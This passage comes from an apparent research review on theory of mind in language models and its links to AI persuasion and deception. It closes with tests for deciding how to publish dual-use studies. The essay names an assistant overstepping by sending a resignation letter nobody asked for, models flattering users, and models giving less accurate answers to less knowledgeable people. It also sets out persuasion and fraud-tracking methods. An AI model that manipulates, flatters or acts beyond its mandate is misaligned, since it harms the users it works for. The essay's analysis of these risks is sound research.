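This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write rather than from better insight into the listener. But the limit reduced more than the number of facts, since shorter replies also leave less room to respond to what someone has said. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well they felt understood.

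Human persuaders who attended to the listener didn't do better either. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Theory of mind may have made the debaters better than the slowed AI at choosing the claim that mattered to a particular person, though the experiment wasn't designed to show this. Coaching increased the debaters' factual claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five afterwards. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better.

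The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so it again relied on information.

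Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment found no lasting effect on giving.

The team published 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a persuasive model. This concern is realistic, because the 2025 reward model was trained on 56,283 such conversations. For mass persuasion, such a dataset may well be riskier to publish than a method that raises scores on false-belief stories.

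### Where tailoring helped

Smaller experiments have found larger benefits from personal information. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate online with either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents basic facts such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had these facts, but without them its advantage was not statistically significant. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) also cites a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which personalised messages written by ChatGPT were significantly more persuasive than non-personalised ones.

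These results don't necessarily contradict the small gain in the 2025 experiments. The models and tasks were different, and smaller experiments are more likely to exaggerate an effect. For political conversations with recent models, the much larger study deserves more weight.

But even that study measured the value of extra information about a person, not the value of theory of mind. The models without personal information still had everything the person wrote, over seven turns on average, and could adapt to it. A model that is good at inferring people's beliefs from conversation might gain least from being given those beliefs in advance. In the same study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Some of this difference may come from adapting to the listener, although a conversation also has room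 for more facts.

Dönmez and Falenska found signs of such adaptation in older models. They had GPT-3.5 and two small open models reply to posts from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The replies tended to match the social intent of the original post, for example by sharing knowledge in response to a post that shared knowledge. Human replies that match in this way are more likely to change the poster's mind. In 83 per cent of comparisons, crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human reply that had done so.

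However, the crowdworkers were judging how somebody else would react, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion. Nearly all the models' replies also contained expressions of trust such as "I understand your perspective", whatever the post was about. This looks more like a product of training than a response to each poster's state of mind.

### Can models plan around someone's beliefs?

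*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more direct test, a game called MindGames in which the persuader must find out what someone thinks and use that to persuade them.

The persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. In one version, the proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. There are nine facts about these effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. At first the target prefers C. Learning two of the four facts would make it switch to A, but learning all four would make it choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two and withhold the others, and it isn't allowed to lie.

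The target was a computer program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent. When the persuader had to ask, people succeeded 29 per cent of the time, while o1-preview did not reliably beat a chance level of 10 per cent. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23 per cent.

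The team then tested a newer model, o3, on human targets as well as the program (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*). o3 again did no better than chance when the program's beliefs and wishes were hidden. But it outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, whether they acted out assigned preferences or used their own. So a model that was bad at finding out what its target believed was still good at persuading people, perhaps because people respond to rhetoric that the program ignored.

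This is strong evidence that persuasion doesn't require this kind of theory of mind, but theory of mind might still help. The model's lead over people was statistically significant when the persuaders could see information about the target's beliefs or preferences. Models may therefore use such information well once they have it and mainly fail to ask for it. If so, a training method that taught them to ask the right questions would deserve more caution than one that improved their answers to false-belief questions like the one about Sally. Models newer than o3 may already be better at asking.

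### Children who learn to lie

Nguyen supports the link between theory of mind and deception with a 2021 meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta, in which children with better theory of mind tended to lie more. This is a correlation, and both abilities develop with age, along with language and self-control.

A 2015 experiment by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues provides better evidence of causation. The researchers took three-year-olds who had been unable to lie and taught some of them about mental states such as beliefs. Those children began to deceive consistently in a game. Children who were taught about physical concepts instead were much less likely to do so.

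In young children, theory of mind seems to make lying possible. A child who doesn't realise that others can hold false beliefs would see no point in trying to deceive them. But a language model has been trained on many examples of lies, so it may be able to produce a convincing one before it can track anyone's beliefs. The children also had a reason to lie, because they wanted to win the game. Whether a model has anything like a reason to lie depends on its training and instructions, and a higher score on a false-belief test doesn't change those.

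Street cites studies in which children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and others in which children who lead bullying understand people better than their followers and victims do. Children seem to use theory of mind for whatever they already want to do.

### What a better understanding of people is good for

Users often leave out what they really want. In Street's example, someone who asks for help with a tax return may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how tax works. A model that infers the right meaning saves the user from explaining. A wrong inference can be harmful if the model can act on its own. If a user complains about her boss, for example, an assistant might send a resignation letter when she only wanted help with a difficult email.

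Theory of mind could also improve explanations. A tutoring model that can identify what a pupil has misunderstood about fractions can correct that mistake and skip what the pupil already knows. But adapting to users can also harm them. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to people who seem less knowledgeable, who are also the least able to notice the errors.

The evidence on cooperation is weaker than it first appears. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 simulated negotiations between language models. One model proposed how to split $10, and the other accepted or refused, for up to five rounds. Asking the models to reason about their own or each other's beliefs, desires and intentions made them behave more like people. However, most effects of the reasoning methods disappeared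 when the researchers' statistical analysis accounted for similarities between games. Behaving more like people also doesn't always mean cooperating, since the researchers expected a "greedy" proposer to keep at least 70 per cent of the money.

A model that understands intentions might refuse to help users who intend harm. Street imagines someone asking which knot is hardest to untie. A climber and a kidnapper could ask this in the same words, and only the rest of the conversation might show which one is asking. Such a model might also warn a pensioner that a friendly caller is leading her to believe something false to get her money.

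People need some protection of this kind. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had lied. Fact-checking needs little theory of mind and would help against persuasion that relies on large numbers of claims. It would help less against a fraudster who says mostly true things and leaves out the one fact that matters. To detect that kind of deception, a model would have to notice what the victim has been led to believe.

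All these benefits are plausible, but the evidence that theory of mind produces them is no stronger than the evidence that it produces harm.

### Does alignment need the same ability?

Some of these benefits amount to alignment, since they help a model do what people intend. Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation, so a model that follows them literally will sometimes miss what the user meant. General principles don't spell out every case either. Street cites one that Anthropic has used in training, which is to give responses that encourage "a sense of brotherhood", among other things. To apply it, a model has to predict how a response will affect people.

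Ward discusses a theory by the philosopher Paul Grice that strengthens the case further. According to Grice, when a speaker means something, she intends the listener to recognise her intention. If that is right, communication depends on theory of mind, and a model stripped of this ability could not hold a good conversation.

One objection is that a manipulator needs the same accuracy. Street agrees, writing that the risk of deception and manipulation grows as a model's inferences become more accurate and cover more levels of belief. A model that can infer what a user wants to hear can also flatter her, perhaps by confirming a political prejudice when she had hoped to choose the best candidate. Serving people well may require understanding what they want, but that understanding doesn't guarantee that a model will serve them well.

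The ability may still be more useful to a manipulator than to a helper. A helpful assistant that is unsure what a user means can ask, but a fraudster has to infer which of a victim's false beliefs she would be slowest to question, because he can't ask her directly, although he can learn a lot from innocent-looking questions. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit by training models to check what users mean, without making them much better at guessing what people haven't said. Nguyen suggests more technical ways to keep the useful parts of theory of mind and reduce the risks, including steering and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities). Nobody has yet shown that these methods can separate a tutor's understanding of a pupil from a fraudster's understanding of a victim.

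### From test scores to influence

None of these experiments measured whether raising a model's theory-of-mind score, while keeping its other abilities the same, changed its influence over people. The reward model made other models more persuasive, but the researchers didn't test those models' theory of mind. MindGames measured planning and persuasion without improving either. CoSToM comes closest to such a test, but nobody tried its replies on the people they were meant to persuade.

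The persuasion experiments also cover only some kinds of influence. Researchers paid strangers to discuss public issues in text for a few minutes. In such conversations, an argument that works on one person will often work on many others. Fraud can take weeks, and the fraudster may have to maintain a particular false belief, notice when the victim begins to doubt it and change the story. Keeping track of what the victim believes could then matter much more than reciting facts. The link between theory of mind and harm therefore looks weak in political persuasion, where researchers have studied it most, and remains almost untested in fraud, where it could be much stronger.

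## How can researchers judge a particular study before publishing it?

A researcher with a finished draft can find out what it would add to what people can already do. She can't look up how dangerous it is, because nobody has measured how much a higher theory-of-mind score adds to a model's influence over people. Researchers have proposed several tests for assessing what a draft would add. Most take little effort, and each catches things that others miss.

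### What could a reader do afterwards?

One test is to ask what a competent reader could do after reading the paper that she couldn't do before. It helps to describe the reader, because an engineer with a rented graphics card and a fraudster with a chatbot subscription would gain different things from the same paper. Researchers could try this test with two colleagues from other projects, giving one the draft and the code, the other only the draft, and each of them two days to reproduce the main result. If only the first succeeds, the code matters a lot for reproducing the work.

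How much a study adds depends heavily on what its readers already had. PICTURE, the prompting method by Jeon and Lee, raised GPT-3.5's score on one set of false-belief questions by 45 points, from 41 to 86 per cent. SimToM, an older public prompt, had already reached 70, so PICTURE improved on what was available by about 16 points. For readers who could pay for GPT-4o, which scored 89 without any special prompt, the paper added five points, the difference between PICTURE and SimToM on that model.

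This test works well for papers that give methods others can follow, but poorly for papers that mainly contribute ideas. A colleague given the induction heads paper and two days would not have built anything better, but the paper later helped inspire a new architecture.

### Measuring a model before and after

If a study changes a model, its authors can measure the change. They test the ability they were studying (the target) and a range of unrelated abilities, such as mathematics and programming, before and after the intervention:

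Δ_target = T_after − T_before

Δ_general = G_after − G_before

A positive Δ_general suggests the capabilities externality that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about. If only the target score rises, the study does little to speed up AI in general, but it may still help with specific misuse. Researchers also need a control, such as steering in a random direction or training on unrelated dialogues, because almost any intervention changes some scores a little.

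A benchmark paper may change no model, so it has no before and after. Its authors can instead check how closely scores on their benchmark follow general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues did this for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that captures most of the variation between models. That sum is model i's general capability score:

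gᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight. They then ranked the models by g and by the benchmark under study, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety simply by building a more capable model.

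If an ability is dangerous, a high correlation (ρ) suggests that general progress will bring it anyway, so one paper about it probably changes little. A low ρ means that an ability such as choosing which of a victim's false beliefs to maintain may not come from general progress alone, so a paper that supplies it could make a large difference, even though a low ρ would reassure someone worried about general acceleration.

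Both measurements are reliable only if the tests are sound. A model could learn the rule that solves 95 per cent of the Hi-ToM benchmark, and it would then show a large Δ_target without understanding anyone's beliefs any better. Neither measurement can show what readers will later build.

### What would others do anyway?

One reader of Christiano's 2023 post on sharing test results thought researchers should first ask whether other people would do the same work anyway. His example was ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If people are about to build such a program, testers who first try a similar one under controlled conditions improve on what would have happened. But testers who build a better version that nobody else would have tried may make things worse. He admitted that nobody knows in advance what other people will try.

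Authors have some evidence about whether somebody else would soon find the same method, much of it in their own related-work section. Jeon and Lee describe ten earlier methods for improving theory of mind without training the main model, seven of which hide events that a character doesn't know about. With so much similar work, somebody else would probably have found a prompt like PICTURE fairly soon. An author who can name no similar work has less reason to assume this, although others may have similar work they haven't published.

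Estimating how soon another group would publish the same method is more informative than asking whether one would. If another group would publish it in four months, the researchers are responsible for roughly four months of its use, good and bad. They should make this estimate before deciding what they would like to do, because "someone else will do it" is a convenient answer. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this answer can be true for every group in a field and still lead them all to a bad result.

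### Can the authors state the finding without the recipe?

Researchers can try to write the study's abstract without telling the reader how to get the improvement. This is easy for half of the work on CoSToM, the training method by Li and colleagues. The abstract could report that two models encode mental states mostly in their early layers, which is a complete finding that a reader can't use alone to train anything. PICTURE fails the test because its main finding, that models answer better when the text makes a character's ignorance explicit, also tells the reader how to get the improvement.

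The exercise shows whether partial release is possible, but not whether it would achieve much. A skilled reader may work out the missing step, and a reader who can't won't be able to check the result.

### A checklist and a rule of thumb

Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist of eight questions that conferences could add to their own checklists. Five are about whether the authors have stated the intended use of their artefacts, and whether anyone could use the artefacts for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate people, for example with disinformation. The other three are about whether the authors used the resources available to them to limit misuse, whether their institution gave them ethics training that covered misuse, and whether its ethics board reviewed the artefacts for dual use and approved them.

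The checklist makes authors think about misuse, which many don't otherwise do. In the survey behind it, 77 per cent of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked about prevention, respondents most often said they took no steps (31.8 per cent). The sample was small, but the results suggest that a simple reminder could help.

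But the checklist doesn't help much in choosing between options. An honest author would probably answer yes to the manipulation question for nearly every method in theory of mind, including a prompt that helps a tutor. None of the questions covers how much better a model becomes, who could already do the same thing, or what would happen without the paper. Kaffee and colleagues left out a separate question about crime because they found it too broad and thought the others covered it. Researchers therefore have to treat fraud, perhaps the most obvious misuse of this research, as a form of manipulation.

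The two researchers who described four audiences for interpretability work instead suggested a rule of thumb: foundational insights carry more risk than probes or another example of a known mechanism. They also distinguished between results on the same topic. They expected a solution to superposition that only lists the concepts in a model's activations to be less useful to developers than a basic insight into how Transformers combine those concepts.

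This rule sorts papers quickly, but it can fail, as CoSToM shows. CoSToM turned a detection method, its tool for reading mental states, into a training method. A method for reading a model can be used for training whenever its errors can guide changes to the model's weights. Researchers who describe their work as "only a probe" should check whether a reader could use it to train a model.

### Putting numbers on the choice

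The answers can go into a simple comparison. Set the value of keeping the study private at zero. The expected value of releasing it in some form is then

V = B − s × p × H

B is the benefit to everyone who uses the release well, p is the chance that someone uses it to do serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and s is the share of that harm that would not have happened without the release.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a team has a steering method that makes a model better at tracking false beliefs. Releasing everything has a benefit of 10 and a 2 per cent chance of causing 200 units of harm, half of which would have happened anyway. The expected value is 10 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 200 = 8. Releasing the paper without the code lowers the benefit to 7, because fewer people can check or use the method, and lowers the chance of harm to 0.5 per cent. The expected value is then 7 − 0.5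 × 0.005 × 200 = 6.5, so full release is slightly better.

A researcher might also assume a one in a thousand chance that the method leads to a disaster of size 20,000, again with half of it due to the release. This adds 0.5 × 0.001 × 20,000 = 10 points of expected harm, five times the expected harm from ordinary misuse. If the disaster would require the code, the researcher might assume that withholding it cuts the chance to one in five thousand, but withholding the code doesn't help if the idea is enough.

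| Release | Ordinary misuse only | With a rare disaster that needs the code | With a rare disaster that needs only the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Paper without code | 6.5 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different option scores best in each column, although only a one-in-a-thousand possibility has changed. Rare benefits can be as large as rare harms. Suppose the method had the same small chance of leading to a reliable fraud detector worth 20,000, and half of that benefit was likewise due to the release. The two extreme terms would then cancel, and the totals would again match the first column. Anyone who includes an unlikely disaster in the sum should therefore look equally hard for unlikely benefits.

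Nobody knows these numbers, so the comparison is more useful for finding out which of them matter. In the first column, withholding the code gives up 3 points of benefit. Each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of serious misuse is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 200 = 1 point. The team should withhold the code only if releasing it would raise that chance by more than 3 percentage points. Colleagues may be able to argue usefully about whether it would, even if they could never agree on a value for H.

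A record of harmless papers is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, a laboratory that publishes fifty papers has a 95 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰) of causing none. Fifty harmless papers would rule out only risks above about 6 per cent per paper, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 harmless papers. Even these figures assume that every paper carries the same risk and that the laboratory would notice any harm it caused. The two researchers who proposed the rule of thumb warned that five minor publications without harm don't show that a major one will go well.

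### DialToM, a benchmark

Three recent theory-of-mind papers show how the tests work in practice. All three are public, but researchers can treat them as drafts and ask what their authors should have released.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 5,943 passages of real conversation in which one person counsels, comforts or tries to persuade another. In one task, a model reads a passage and chooses the right description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it sees only a summary of those mental states and chooses which of four continuations follows from them. Most of the 14 models did well on the first task but scored near or below chance (25 per cent) on the second. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80 to 87 per cent on the second task.

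This is characterisation, but one experiment goes further. Mistral 24B, a much weaker model than Gemini, scored 6 per cent on the counselling questions by itself and 60 per cent when Yadav and colleagues gave it Gemini's written reasoning. With GPT-5's reasoning, it scored only 7 per cent. They conclude that Gemini's skill is transferable, but Mistral may simply have followed Gemini to its conclusion, because they masked references to the answer options but kept the passages in which Gemini ruled options out. A reader who wanted to use this method would also need Gemini's reasoning for every new question, and could use Gemini's answers instead. The reasoning would be more useful to a developer who had thousands of examples and fine-tuned a small model on them.

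The best argument for full publication is that it lets other people measure a worrying ability and check the benchmark. They have reason to check it. Random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 6 per cent suggests that something leads models to choose the wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote those answers, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. Publication also reveals little that was secret, because the conversations were already public and two other groups, including the team that made CoSToM, had found the same gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour.

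The benchmark links people's trust and desires to what they say next, including in conversations where someone asks them for money. A developer could use it to train a model that predicts how a target will react, much as the reward model did in the political experiments. This is one argument for releasing nothing. But GPT-4o also produced the underlying descriptions of mental states, so a group with that aim could make its own set.

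A partial release would keep some questions private, so that developers can't train on the whole test, and would withhold the full set of Gemini's reasoning. This seems best because it protects the benchmark and barely inconveniences honest users. Yadav and colleagues come fairly close to this, publishing the questions and code but offering the models' outputs only on request. Their stated reason is to let others verify the results now that Google has discontinued that version of Gemini, not to prevent misuse.

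### Chulo and Joshi, steering as analysis

A reader would gain very little capability from the Gemma experiment by Chulo and Joshi, because the steered model still got most questions wrong, and the steering method, the stories and Gemma's weights were already public. Nobody knows whether steering made Gemma better or worse at other things, because Chulo and Joshi don't report any test of general ability, which would have taken an afternoon.

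The strongest reason to release everything is that the paper needs checking. With the code and the list of examples, outsiders could find out why its reported effects vary and whether the steering examples overlap with the test stories. Chulo and Joshi left the link to the code out of their submitted version because of the review process.

Full release is by far the best option here. Permanently withholding only the steering direction would protect almost nothing, because anyone able to use it could compute another from the public stories. Withholding it would also remove the easiest way for others to find an error. The case for releasing nothing is weak. If attention to emotion really helps models infer beliefs, the paper might show a designer of manipulative chatbots where to start, but the experiment supports that idea only weakly, and fraudsters already know that feelings matter.

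### CoSToM, steering as improvement

CoSToM is the hardest case of the three because it produces a model whose replies judges found more persuasive. The training sets contain 1,335 negotiation examples and 10,355 persuasion examples, both from existing benchmarks. Training requires two copies of the model in memory, but a competent engineer with the code could probably repeat the work on another open model within days.

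Li and colleagues could defend full release on the grounds that ordinary fine-tuning already gave much of the improvement and in some comparisons did about as well. Their models have seven or eight billion parameters, so a fraudster might do better by prompting a much larger open model. Evidence on political persuasion also suggests that facts matter more than insight into the listener. Academics who work on tutoring or counselling also need methods for open models, and this one costs little to use.

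The argument for releasing nothing is that little is known about the method's effects. Li and colleagues expect it to extend to large models, but they report results only from small ones. They did not test the replies on real people, and their main results include no test of general ability. A method that added little to a small model might add more to a strong one, and code cannot be withdrawn once it is released. But keeping everything private would also hide the map of the layers, which is interesting in itself and poses much less risk.

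A team could instead publish the map, the results and an outline of the method, and delay the code. Withholding the code permanently would mainly stop people who can run a training script but can't write one, because the loss function is one line long and a skilled reader could rebuild the rest. A delay of a few months would give the team time to run the method on a large open model, compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, and test both on consenting adults. They could release the code if CoSToM barely beat fine-tuning, but if it made people much easier to persuade, the delay would have been justified. Since these tests would reduce the uncertainty with little effort, a staged release is more attractive than releasing the code immediately or never.

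### What the authors wrote

Theory-of-mind researchers have discussed misuse in their papers since at least 2023. That year, Melanie Sclar's group, which later made ExploreToM, published SymbolicToM, a method that records each character's beliefs in graphs. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM. The table compares the ethics statements in these two papers with those in the more recent papers.

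| Paper | Harms the authors name | Estimate of uplift | Stated effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymbolicToM | Wrong or biased inferences, use on private situations, agents that learn to deceive people | None | None |
| Wilf and colleagues | Inferring mental states without consent, deceptive persuasion, biased treatment of users | None | None |
| Jeon and Lee | Deceptive dialogue, persuasion that exploits false beliefs, inference without consent, bias | None | None |
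| Yadav and colleagues | Bad advice to distressed users, surveillance, micro-targeting, manipulation | None | Public release for non-commercial use |
| Li and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Chulo and Joshi | No ethics statement | None | None |

Four of the six teams name serious and plausible harms, but none estimates how much its own work would add to them. Jeon and Lee had most of what they needed for such an estimate, since their results already compare PICTURE with the best earlier prompts and with a stronger model. In two sentences, they could have stated PICTURE's gain over the best public prompt and how much smaller that gain is for anyone with access to GPT-4o. Readers could then have judged whether the warning about persuasive chatbots was urgent. The warning they wrote would fit almost any paper in the field, and it closely resembles the one Wilf and colleagues wrote three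 years earlier.

Yadav and colleagues are the only ones who argue for their decision to publish. They write that hiding evaluation methods doesn't prevent misuse and "simply blinds the AI safety community to potential harm". This is a good reason to release a benchmark, but they treat the choice as all or nothing. They don't explain why the public needs every question, or whether the reasoning that helped Mistral should be handled separately. The non-commercial terms might restrain a company, but not a fraudster. The university's review board approved both collecting and releasing the data, which is more than most authors can report.

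Earlier researchers mostly left the hard decisions to later ones. Sclar and colleagues deliberately used simple stories about fictional characters rather than real people, and wrote that future work on dialogue would need special care because agents might learn to exploit what people don't know. They thought such abilities were still far off. Wilf and colleagues advised researchers who build systems that interact with people to consider the possible outcomes, especially when a system might change people's beliefs without their noticing. CoSToM trains models on negotiation and persuasion, which is close to the kind of work these researchers had in mind, but its ethics section covers only the licences of the datasets and models.

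Statements like these may still have effects that go unreported, such as a team deciding not to build a dataset. But nothing in the six papers shows that thinking about misuse led anyone to hold something back.

### Choosing the project

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper argued that the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish. If they are right, a team has already made the more important decision by the time it writes its ethics statement. Casper added that people who take on risky work should not share in any windfall from it. Few company researchers could meet that condition, since many own shares in their employer.

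Their advice is easiest to follow when a safer project would answer the same question. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether better internal representations of mental states lead to better conversation. They could have tested this on tutoring dialogues, in which the model has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. The result would still have been dual-use, since a fraudster can also exploit misunderstandings, but the team wouldn't have trained and published a model for persuasion.

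Researchers can't always foresee what they will find, however. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once the code or data exists, which is one reason to run the tests both when planning a study and before releasing it. Most of their respondents worked in universities, where an ethics board could help with the first round. Kaffee and colleagues describe a board that Michael Bernstein and others tried out in 2021, which reviewed research proposals for their effects on society, including dual use. The researchers changed their proposals in response, while changes were still easy to make.
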